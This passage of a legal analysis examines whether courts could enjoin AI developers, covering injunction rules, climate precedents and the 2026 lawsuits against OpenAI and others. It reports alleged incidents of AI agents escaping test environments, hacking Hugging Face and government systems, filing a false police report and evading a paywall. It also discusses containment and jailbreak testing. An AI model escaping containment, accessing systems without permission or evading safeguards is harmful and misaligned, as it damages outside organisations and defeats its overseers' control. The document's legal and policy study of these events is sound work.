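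Because the order cannot refer to other documents, a federal judge who wanted a developer to keep the promises in its published safety framework could not just order it to follow the framework. The order would have to set out each promise in full, so it could not include the vague ones.

Rule 65 also limits who must obey an injunction. The order binds the parties, their officers and employees, and anyone who knows of it and actively works with them, so a competitor doing similar work on its own can continue.

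### Who pays if the order was a mistake?

A preliminary injunction may stop something that turns out to be lawful. Rule 65 therefore requires the claimant to give security, usually a bond, to cover the defendant's losses if the court should not have granted the order. The federal government is exempt. English judges normally require the claimant to promise to cover such losses, which is called an undertaking in damages.

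The amount of security required varies widely. Ryan wanted the group at Pine Island to post $5 million, Ryan's estimate of what delay would cost. Biren set the minimum of $2,000, partly because the city's failure to produce documents had helped make the halt necessary. In *Richland/Wilkin Joint Powers Authority v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, a federal judge in the same state required nothing, reasoning that courts generally waive security in public-interest environmental cases. But in Wisconsin a judge agreed to halt construction of a power line only if environmental groups posted $32 million, according to WPR's *Wisconsin environmental groups win temporary halt on construction of Cardinal-Hickory Creek Line*.

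Full security would put most AI cases out of reach. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and an injunction leaves them idle for 180 days:

100,000 × $2 × 24 × 180 = $864 million

Hardly any charity could post a bond that large. The judge could reduce the sum, but then the developer might never recover its losses if it won. An order that delayed only the release of a finished model, and left the chips free for other work, would cost the developer less and justify a smaller bond.

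### What happened after *Urgenda*

When the Supreme Court confirmed the *Urgenda* order in December 2019, the Dutch government had one year left to comply. The order required emissions to be 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020, and in 2019 they were about 18% below it.

The government closed a coal power station in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, several years early. In March 2020 it lowered the daytime speed limit on motorways to 100 kilometres an hour, mainly to reduce nitrogen pollution. In April it announced a package costing about €3 billion, which included help for homeowners to save energy and limits on the remaining coal plants. Those limits began only in 2022, too late to count, and the government lifted them that June because Russia was cutting gas supplies to Europe.

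Early official figures put the 2020 cut at 24.5%, which would have breached the order. Later revisions raised it to about 25.5%. The Netherlands had emitted roughly 221 million tonnes in 1990, so it met the target with only about a million tonnes to spare.

Without the pandemic, the country would almost certainly have missed the target. Lockdowns reduced traffic emissions alone by more than the margin by which the country met it. A mild winter and cheap gas, which replaced coal in power stations, also helped. In 2021 emissions rose again, to about 24% below the 1990 level. But even with the pandemic, the country might have missed the target if it had not closed the coal plant, which had emitted more than a million tonnes a year. That depends on how much coal other plants burned in its place.

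A numerical target is easy to check, but a defendant can meet a single deadline through luck as well as good policy. The rebound in emissions in 2021 did not breach any order, because the courts had set a figure only for 2020. A limit on total emissions over several years would have been harder to meet by luck, though the judges would have needed evidence for each year's figure.

### Supervising a technical order

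A court can often supervise a halt to an activity more easily than it can supervise efforts to make the activity safer. Ryan argued that an injunction would turn the court into a construction overseer. Biren called this hyperbole, since there would be no construction to oversee. Easier supervision gives judges a practical reason to prefer a suspension, although *Geertson* favors a milder order.

A judge who lets a technical activity continue under conditions usually needs help checking that the defendant complies. American courts can appoint a monitor, sometimes called a special master, to inspect the defendant's work and report back. Microsoft's 2002 antitrust settlement created a committee of three technical experts with access to the company's source code. The settlement also required Microsoft to give other companies documentation that would let their software work with Windows. The court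 planned to supervise Microsoft for five years, but producing usable documentation took so long that it extended its supervision until 2011.

Monitors can also cause conflict. After a judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, she appointed a lawyer to monitor its compliance with competition law. Apple objected to his fee of $1,100 an hour and his requests to interview senior executives, but an appeals court let him continue.

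Monitoring an AI developer would raise further problems. The monitor might need access to the model's weights, which would give thieves another way to steal them, so inspections would probably have to take place on the company's premises. Most people with the right skills work for the developer, its rivals or organisations they fund. Test results would need interpretation, so a monitor could say with far more confidence whether the company ran a required test than whether the model is safe.

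The technology would also keep changing. Under *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a federal judge can modify a long-running order if facts or law have changed significantly. Either side could then ask for new tests when the old ones became useless, though this would require repeated hearings.

Elias and colleagues show that if a defendant ignores an order to do something, the federal rules let the court have someone else do it at the defendant's expense. An engineering firm could dig up Norfield's drums under this rule. Few outsiders could repair an AI model that only the company's engineers understand, so a judge would more likely impose fines or order the company to switch it off.

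### Conduct in other countries

An injunction acts on a person or company, so a court with authority over a defendant can forbid it to do something abroad. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch Co.* (1952), the US Supreme Court held that a federal court could stop a Texas resident from putting the Bulova name on watches he assembled and sold in Mexico City. A court in California could in principle order a company based there to stop training a model in a data centre overseas. But the claimant would have to show that the law behind the claim covers foreign conduct, and American courts now presume that a federal statute covers only domestic conduct unless Congress clearly provided otherwise.

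Foreign courts may refuse to enforce an order. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order requiring Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. The company had been selling products based on a competitor's trade secrets. Google then went to a federal court in California, which blocked enforcement of the order in the United States.

The Canadian courts could still punish Google in Canada, where it does business. They would have had little power over a search company with no staff, property or customers there. A court that restrained one AI developer would likewise have little power over foreign rivals with no presence in its country.

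## Lawsuits asking courts to halt or restrict AI development

American courts have little power over foreign AI developers, but several leading developers are American. Dozens of people have sued OpenAI for harm they say ChatGPT has already done. A few claimants instead want courts to limit models that do not exist yet. An early example is *Hunt v. OpenAI*, brought in Hawaii in 2025. Hawaii's state courts are a fairly good place for a private person to challenge a public danger, because *Akau* lets residents sue over a public nuisance without showing a special injury.

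Public officials and established nonprofits brought the larger cases of 2026:

| Claimants | Court | Main legal basis | Limit sought on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, in June | Circuit court in Highlands County | Consumer protection law and public nuisance | No new OpenAI models without independently approved safeguards |
| Eight states, in October | A state court in each | Consumer protection law | In some of the suits, no self-improving models unless OpenAI shows that they are aligned |
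| Four nonprofits, in November | San Francisco Superior Court | California's Unfair Competition Law | No models more capable than those of the filing date, and no AI-run research into stronger ones |

Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, and nobody had reported a ruling on the nonprofits' request.

### Florida's request for independent safeguards

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) has ten counts, including negligence, defective design, public nuisance, and unfair and deceptive trade practices. The state alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted, while OpenAI advertised it as safe for teenagers. In the design claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI and Altman released ChatGPT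 even though, by their own account, it could cause human extinction.

Florida asked for money, including penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and for permanent orders against the practices it called unlawful, in particular collecting young children's data without parental consent and misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It did not ask the court to stop OpenAI from developing models.

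Florida requested a temporary injunction on 28 September, after the case had moved to a federal court and back. The injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent safeguards and keep minors off ChatGPT, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). It would bind Altman as well as the company, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026) quotes the state's demand for "third-party approved safety guardrails".

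Uthmeier argued that the matter was urgent because OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to Walker and Lotz (2026) in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*. He relied on incidents in which OpenAI's systems had allegedly broken free of their constraints, hacked into other organisations' servers and entered government websites. Sometimes OpenAI did not know this was happening, according to Sutton (2026) in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*. The best-known of these incidents happened in July, which helps explain why Florida asked for so much more in September than in June.

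Florida law gives the state some advantages over an ordinary claimant. Its consumer protection statute lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone "likely to violate" it. In *Metropolitan Dade County v. O'Brien* (1995), a Florida appeal court also presumed irreparable harm because a government was seeking an injunction to enforce its police power, the general power to protect health and safety. If a judge applied that presumption, Florida would not have to prove irreparable harm, the most difficult part of the *Winter* test.

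But the motion fits the lawsuit poorly. A temporary injunction is supposed to protect what the claimant could win at trial. In *De Beers Consolidated Mines v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court overturned a preliminary injunction freezing property that no final judgment in the case could have affected. OpenAI could similarly argue that halting development goes beyond a case about a chatbot's effects on its users. Florida could reply that its nuisance claim asks the court to "halt the threat of future harm", or it could amend its complaint.

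The location of AI development is a further problem. In June, Florida sought to stop unlawful practices "in the State of Florida". OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so an order against building models would mostly govern work done thousands of kilometres away. An order restricting who may use ChatGPT in Florida would be much easier to defend.

### Eight more states

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that large parts of the complaints are identical because the states coordinated their cases and share lawyers. But the cases are separate, so the nine state courts with similar claims before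 them, including Florida's, could reach different answers.

The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They say it gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages people to harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI collects children's data without proper consent and that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, have committed computer crimes. Iowa makes a separate claim about testing such agents.

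Eight U.S. states have sued OpenAI, and most of the orders they want concern ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) adds that the states seek fines of up to $50,000 per violation and limits on testing advanced models.

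The demand for limits on testing began before the lawsuits. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) and its allies alleged that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block risky hacking and had not confirmed that its test environment was really isolated. According to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), the coalition told OpenAI to stop all tests of the kind that led to the hacking until it showed that it could run them responsibly.

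Such a condition puts the burden of proof on the company, much as the precautionary principle does in *Telstra*. American consumer law does not normally do this. The proposed condition for self-improving models would be very hard to satisfy, and so might amount to a ban, because researchers have no generally accepted way to prove that a model is aligned. A condition that OpenAI must prove its test environment has no route to the internet would be far easier to meet and to check.

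OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT and would keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also said it wanted states to make policy for the whole industry, not just one company. In this reply, OpenAI addressed the claims about teenagers but not the testing of agents.

Consumer protection law is an awkward basis for restricting research. If OpenAI misled parents, the obvious remedy is an order to stop misleading them, but a company could correct all its advertising and still train a dangerous model. To restrict research, the states have to show that the training or testing is itself unfair. Under the common definition used in Florida's complaint, a practice is unfair if it causes a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Hugging Face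 could hardly have avoided being hacked by another company's experiment, but it was not hacked as OpenAI's customer. Iowa's separate claim is the most promising of the eight for restricting research because it concerns the tests themselves, not what OpenAI told the public.

### The nonprofits' case against five developers

On 12 November four nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. The suit is mostly about the risk of catastrophe, unlike the states' suits, which mostly concern a chatbot.

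Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with incidents from 2026. The nonprofits allege that:

- hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked into an outside company, and OpenAI did not notice for days
- agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library
- an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database
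- an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police
- an AI model got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data

No court has made findings about any of these events, but the nonprofits are not the only source for the July incident. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, OpenAI acknowledged it, Hugging Face published its own findings, and outside researchers examined parts of it. Some details may still be in dispute. In August the attorneys general described one agent escaping, while the nonprofits describe hundreds.

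The news reports behind the list attribute these incidents to systems made by OpenAI or Anthropic. An injunction has to rest on each defendant's own conduct, so for Google, Meta and SpaceX, the nonprofits will need to show incidents involving those companies' models or prove that all frontier models share the same defect.

The nonprofits also quote the companies' leaders. Altman said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. These statements are not equally valuable as admissions. For example, the complaint also quotes a blog post that Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI announced its existence, so he was not speaking for the company.

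Two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic warned in a filing for its planned share sale that a catastrophic AI incident might do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The warning is good evidence that damages would be an inadequate remedy, since a developer that cannot insure against a loss probably cannot pay for it either. It is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list even remote dangers in such filings.

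### Five practices and one statute

The nonprofits call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

1. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.
2. Developing artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence that far exceeds human abilities.
3. Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
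4. Deploying systems that hack into other people's computers.
5. Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The advocacy groups suing to freeze new AI models rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. They hope this will meet the statute's requirement of lost money or property.

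The statute suits a claim about the future because it lets a court stop anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful or unfair practice. The nonprofits rely on both "unlawful" and "unfair", as Hetzscholdt explains. Hacking is the easiest of the five practices to call unlawful, because California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer system and take or use its data without permission. The companies would say that nobody there knew what the agents were doing. That defence was stronger in July than it is now, because a developer that has seen its agents break into other systems knows what they may do next time. The word "deploying" is another difficulty, because the Hugging Face incident happened during OpenAI's internal tests, before any release to customers.

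No statute forbids recursive self-improvement or the development of artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofits could instead argue that these practices are unfair. California courts have used several tests of unfairness. Under one, a judge weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, which would turn the case into a dispute about the harms and benefits of AI. Under a stricter test, the practice must conflict with a policy that the legislature has written into law.

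The companies will probably cite *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), in which the California Supreme Court held that judges may not call a practice unfair if the legislature has permitted it or has considered it and decided that nobody should be able to sue. They could point to SB 53, California's disclosure law for frontier developers, but that law does not authorise them to create catastrophic risks.

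### What counts as a public nuisance

The nonprofits can also show that the practices are unlawful by proving that the practices are a public nuisance. California's Penal Code makes maintaining a public nuisance a crime, so doing so is also unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law. If the judge accepts this approach, the nonprofits may avoid the special-injury rule that normally stops private claimants from suing over public nuisances. Florida also relies on public nuisance, but that rule never applied to it because it is a state.

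A claimant in California has to establish several things:

- The conduct affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.
- It interferes with something the law protects, such as health or the free use of property.
- The interference is substantial, so that an ordinary person would find it seriously objectionable.
- It is unreasonable, because the harm outweighs the conduct's social value.
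- The defendant created the nuisance or helped to create it.

ABC News reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computers, which closely follows the second of these requirements. But the incidents of 2026 mostly harmed particular organisations, and breaking into one company's servers is a wrong against that company rather than the public. A released virus or an attack on the power grid would affect the public, but those are future harms.

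If a court finds a public nuisance, it can forbid conduct that would otherwise be legal. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court upheld an injunction that stopped members of a San José gang from appearing together in public within a four-block neighbourhood. The judges had abundant evidence that the gang had already dealt drugs and committed violence there, among other things. The nonprofits have much less evidence of past harm and are asking for a much broader order.

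California courts have also applied public nuisance law to products. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it for indoor use knowing that it poisoned children. AI developers likewise promote products that their leaders call dangerous. But doctors had known for decades that lead paint injured children, and the companies had to pay to remove a hazard that was already on people's walls.

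Other states have moved in the opposite direction. Oklahoma sued the drug company Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers, and in 2019 a trial judge ordered the company to pay $465 million towards the cost of the addiction crisis. In *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned that order by five votes to one. It held that public nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling a lawful product. The majority had three main objections, which apply to AI to different degrees:

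| Objection in the opioid case | Does it apply to an AI developer? |
|---|---|
| A harmful product injures individuals and does not usually violate a right that the public shares | Largely, for a chatbot that harms its users. Much less, for a model that could help start a pandemic |
| A manufacturer does not control its product after selling it | Only if the developer has published the weights. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can change it or switch it off |
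| A manufacturer could face endless liability for things it sold long ago | Hardly, because an injunction concerns what the company does next |

The majority also thought that regulating a legal product was a matter for the legislature, and AI companies can use this part of the ruling most easily. In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court reached a similar result about opioids on narrower grounds, holding that a state product liability statute had replaced such nuisance claims. Neither ruling binds a judge in California or Florida, but Florida's nuisance claim is the more vulnerable of the two to this reasoning because its complaint is largely about what a commercial product did to its users.

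### A freeze at the level of 12 November

The nonprofits want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). One would bar the companies from developing or deploying systems "more capable than their most capable systems" as of the date of the complaint. The other would stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable ones.

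The effect of a freeze based on a date depends on how the judge reads it. Suppose capability can be scored on a single scale. On 12 November, one company sells a model that scores 60 and has an unreleased model that scores 75, while a competitor's best model scores 50. If each company's limit is its own best system, the competitor may not build a model that scores 51. If the limit is the best system that any of the five companies has, the competitor may build one that scores up to 75. Under either reading, the leading company may release the model that scores 75, which is much stronger than anything the public has now, unless the judge counts only models already on sale.

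Capability has no single scale. A new model might be better at medicine and worse at hacking than its predecessor, and the parties would disagree about whether it was "more capable". A court that wanted a clear rule would have to name the tests used to measure capability.

The order against AI-run research is similarly hard to define. An engineer who asks a model to fix a line of code is directing the work, while a system that chooses its own experiments for a month is working autonomously. In many cases between these, a person approves a plan that the AI has written, perhaps without reading it closely. The judge could require a named employee to approve each experiment, but that would not guarantee that the employee understood it.

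The biggest weakness of the freeze is that the evidence concerns existing systems, which allegedly hacked into libraries and databases and which the companies could keep running. The nonprofits answer that today's models are the least capable there will ever be, so if developers cannot control these, they are unlikely to control stronger ones. That inference is reasonable, but the companies will say that control can improve too. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but doubts that it justifies this injunction, pointing out that people use aircraft and medicines without being able to predict their behaviour perfectly. A judge who agreed could still order something narrower, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on any computer that can reach the internet.

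None of the companies had filed a response by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny. The headline of a Law360 article published before the nonprofits sued, "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast", suggests that lawyers were already sceptical of this kind of case.

### Does a voluntary pause make an order unnecessary?

OpenAI has already paused work on its most capable models once without a court order. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused their training and evaluation from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Bot Mutiny, citing Reuters, describes the pause as a response to Florida's filing and as still in force in November. But by OpenAI's dates, the pause began eight days before Florida's motion and ended six weeks before the nonprofits sued.

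American courts are wary when a defendant stops the disputed conduct after being sued, because the defendant could resume it once the case ends. But the claimant must also show that an order is still needed. The US Supreme Court applied both ideas in *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953). The government had sued a man for sitting on the boards of competing companies, and he resigned from some of them. The Court held that his resignations did not end the case, but it upheld the trial judge's refusal of an injunction because the government had not shown a "cognizable danger" that he would sit on competing boards again.

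While the pause lasted, OpenAI could have argued that new models posed no immediate danger to Florida. But a pause of unknown length is a weak defence, because a developer can restart a training run in a day. In the Islington dispute, by contrast, the London council permanently removed the threat to the neighbours' house when it cut down its ash trees. OpenAI has since restarted, so a judge no longer has to predict whether it will.

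OpenAI's better defence now is the safeguards it has added. It says that its frontier training no longer has live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds. If these safeguards work, another escape like July's is less likely. But OpenAI can withdraw them whenever it likes, so Florida could ask the judge to make them compulsory. That would add very little burden, because the company already has them in place.

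The pause may also help the claimants if OpenAI argues that a halt would be ruinous, because the company would have to explain how it managed one for 11 days. That is weak evidence, though, of what an indefinite freeze would cost. The claimants could not easily use the pause to prove that the earlier training was unsafe, because American rules of evidence generally bar them from using a defendant's later precautions as proof of fault. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to take precautions. The claimants could still use the pause to show that a precaution was feasible, if OpenAI denied that it was.

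Voluntary promises raise the same question. EconoTimes reports that on 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord that asks developers to commission outside safety checks and track risks during training. The accord has no compulsory timetable or penalties. The companies could cite it as a reason for courts to leave the matter to the government. The nonprofits would reply that it can't replace an injunction because nobody can enforce it.

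### The lawsuit against slowing down

The nonprofits blame competition for pushing developers towards ever more capable AI. If they are right, the companies could reduce the danger by agreeing to slow down together. Some chief executives have publicly supported a slower pace, according to ABC News. But Bot Mutiny reports that another lawsuit, first covered by CBS News, accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down.

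The most likely legal basis for such a claim is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not exempt itself on safety grounds. AI developers could try to argue that a narrow technical standard, such as a shared safety test, differs from an agreement to build less. An agreement on how fast to improve their models would be much harder to defend.

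The claimants must first prove that there was an agreement. Companies have not necessarily agreed to anything if each decides to slow down, or if their leaders say in public that the industry should. If OpenAI acted alone, its pause would be lawful under this rule.

Antitrust law therefore makes a court order more valuable to a developer that wants to slow down but fears losing ground to its competitors. If a judge imposed the same limit on all five companies, each would be obeying the court rather than an agreement with its rivals. The companies may also jointly ask Congress for a limit, since the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors do not break antitrust law by lobbying together. A settlement would be riskier, because customers could sue the five companies if they ended the nonprofits' case by promising one another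 to stop at the same level of capability.

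## Whether climate reasoning could support an injunction against an AI developer

If a judge is willing to consider halting AI development, the lawyers will have few precedents about software and many about carbon dioxide. A claimant could combine the climate rulings into an argument with six premises:

1. Duty: the developer owes a legal duty that covers the danger, or would violate somebody's right.
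2. Risk: the danger is real enough for a court to act now.
3. Contribution: the developer adds materially to it.
4. Effect: an order would reduce it.
5. Workability: the court can write a clear order and check that the developer obeys it.
6. Balance: the order would do more good than harm.

The claimant must establish all six premises, so the whole argument is much weaker than any one of them. If the claimant had an independent 80% chance of establishing each premise, the chance of establishing all six would be only about 26% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

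The claimant must also have standing. Hunt, who sued OpenAI in Hawaii, argued that his expertise in AI safety gave him a personal stake. In September 2025 a federal judge dismissed his complaint for lack of standing but let him rewrite four of his five claims, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc*. A state attorney general suing in a state court would usually avoid this problem.

Climate rulings point both ways on every premise:

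| Premise | Most helpful ruling | Most harmful ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Shell: a company can owe a duty to limit its emissions | BMW and Mercedes-Benz: civil courts should not decide companies' duties to cut emissions |
| Risk | *Urgenda*: a risk can be "immediate" although the harm is decades away | *Lliuya*: a 1% chance of a shallow flood is not enough |
| Contribution | TotalEnergies: a company must act on a risk it cannot stop alone | *Bellon*: five refineries had too small an effect to detect |
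| Effect | *Massachusetts v. EPA*: slowing the harm is enough | Shell: other dealers might sell the same fuel |
| Workability | Bonaire: a court can set a deadline and let the government choose the targets | *Juliana*: a judge would have to supervise national policy for decades |
| Balance | *Neubauer*: delay has its own cost, because it forces harsher limits later | *Pabai*: judges have no criterion for weighing the economic costs |

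### How well the climate rulings fit AI

Climate reasoning applies most closely to AI developers on the question of duty. The Dutch judges derived Shell's duty from a general standard of care, and American negligence law contains a similar one. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) predicts that tort law will govern most frontier AI development until legislators pass rules that apply before harm occurs. A developer may be easier to hold responsible than an oil company, because courts have long expected people who make or keep dangerous things to control them, whereas almost everyone emits carbon dioxide. A German court can leave emissions to a legislature that has passed detailed climate statutes, but Congress has set no comparable limits on AI for an American court to defer to.

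Contribution is easier to prove than in a climate case if the danger is that a model escapes. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites later investigations of July's Hugging Face incident, which found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later, so nobody had to calculate its percentage share of the harm. Contribution is harder to prove if the danger is misuse. The Paris judges could say that customers inevitably burn the oil they buy, but most people who use an AI model never try to build a weapon. The claimant would have to show how often the model's safeguards fail and what a criminal could do when they fail.

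The climate cases help much less on risk, because the parties in *Urgenda* agreed about the science. AI developers dispute in court the catastrophic risks they warn of in public. In 2023 Sam Altman and Stuart Russell both signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Elon Musk later called Russell as an expert witness, OpenAI asked the judge to exclude his testimony and dismissed his views as "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. Old remarks are also weak evidence. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt quoted Altman's 2015 comment about the end of the world but conceded that Altman was probably joking.

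The AI claimant's argument about risk is stronger than the climate claimant's in one respect. Druzin and colleagues point out that climate change leaves some room for trial and error, while people who lose control of an advanced AI system may never regain it. That supports acting early if the danger is real, but it isn't evidence of the danger.

The reasoning about effect depends partly on physics, because every tonne of carbon dioxide does a little harm and so every cut helps. But keeping one company from training a dangerous model for a year may prevent nothing if a rival trains an equivalent model next month. *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that OpenAI raised a version of this problem against Hunt in October 2025, arguing that barring it from operating in Hawaii would not redress the harms he feared. This was a good answer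 to his request, because the same models would have kept running everywhere else, but it would be a weaker answer to a Californian order about what OpenAI may build.

An injunction against an AI developer would be hard to make workable because dangerous capabilities have no unit of measurement comparable to tonnes of emissions. Regulators have provided little for a court to use instead. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again, so a judge would have to write the conditions for restarting.

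Scholars disagree about whether judges should step in when regulation falls short. Kendrick, writing about opioids, defends public nuisance lawsuits for this purpose. Merrill replies in *The New Public Nuisance* (2023) that these lawsuits offend the rule of law and democratic accountability, and could lead to runaway liability. Neither was writing about AI. An injunction avoids runaway liability because nobody pays damages, but the accountability objection is stronger against an order that decides which technology a country may develop.

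### Three orders compared

The strength of the argument depends on the order the claimant seeks. A judge might consider a freeze on every model above today's capability level, a suspension of one model's release after it fails its own safety tests, or an order that a government regulate frontier AI.

| Premise | Freeze | Suspension | Order to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Arguable | Strong | Weak in the United States, fairly strong in Europe |
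| Risk | Weak | Fairly strong | Arguable |
| Contribution | Varies by company | Strong | Strong only where developers work |
| Effect | Uncertain | Depends on rivals' models | Depends on the country |
| Workability | Weak | Strong | Fairly strong if the government chooses the means |
| Balance | Weak | Usually strong | Depends on the rules it adopts |

### Freezing all more capable models

The nonprofits that sued in November want an order of this kind. The lawyers in Law360's September article were already sceptical of such a case.

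A post on the forum LessWrong, *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, suggests a reason. Its author, who is not a lawyer, writes that the American legal system tries to stop people from repeating roughly the same conduct that has already killed someone, but is reluctant to speculate about what else might. The author still thinks a lawsuit could succeed if people widely accepted the facts about AI's dangers, and compares developers to a builder who uses poor materials in a bridge. But several better-informed people had told the author they were pessimistic. The comparison also shows a weakness in the case for a freeze, because nobody has a standard for AI equivalent to engineers' knowledge of how much weight a bridge must carry.

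The premise about risk is the weakest, because OpenAI's failure to contain particular agents in the July attack does not prove that every more capable model from any of five companies would be too dangerous to build. Hetzscholdt criticises the complaint for treating incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. The two are related, but a company might contain a system it does not fully understand, for instance by keeping it off the internet.

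Better evidence would show how danger changes with capability. Imagine that independent testers ran the same containment test on three generations of models from all five companies, and the models escaped in 2%, 9% and 31% of runs even though the safeguards had improved each time. The companies could reply that the next safeguards would work, but they would have to explain why, much as the Dutch government in *Urgenda* had to explain its delay. With these results, the judge could also write a more workable order, forbidding the companies to train a new generation until the current one passed the test, rather than banning "more capable" models.

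The argument for the freeze is also weak on legal duty, because the nonprofits rely on general words such as "unfair" to prohibit a whole field of research. A judge might also prefer to wait for Congress to act. The Associated Press reports that the Democrats who won control of Congress in November's elections have stressed the need to regulate AI. Waiting a few months for a possible statute is easier to defend than waiting indefinitely, though less so if the danger might arrive first.

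### Suspending one release

The second order is much narrower. Suppose a developer finds that, with its new model's help, people with no training in biology can complete 60% of the steps towards making a dangerous virus, compared with 15% using a search engine. Outside testers get past the model's safeguards in an afternoon. The company still plans to release the model in three weeks.

A judge could forbid the release until an independent laboratory has made 300 attempts to get past the safeguards and failed every time. The claimant would have a strong case on most premises. The company knows about a specific danger in its product, so a duty to take reasonable care is easy to identify, and its test results count as admissions. The order concerns one model and one test, so a judge can check compliance by reading the laboratory's report. The claimant would still have to persuade the judge that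 misuse was likely enough, since the company could argue that few people want to make a virus.

The judge should also understand what the test would prove. If all 300 attempts fail, statisticians can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar attempts would succeed (3 ÷ 300). That may sound safe, but someone who made 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each time would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once:

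1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The judge might therefore require more attempts, or require the company to block users who keep trying.

The weakest premise is that an injunction would reduce the danger, because rivals may already offer equally dangerous models. A suspension in June 2026 raised this problem. Perez reports that the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models after someone demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the suspension may have made little difference to the overall danger.

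A claimant could answer this objection by running the same test on rivals' public models. If novices complete 55% of the steps with a model that is already public, suspending the new one would achieve little. If they complete only 20%, most of the extra danger comes from the new model, and the order would remove that danger until a rival catches up.

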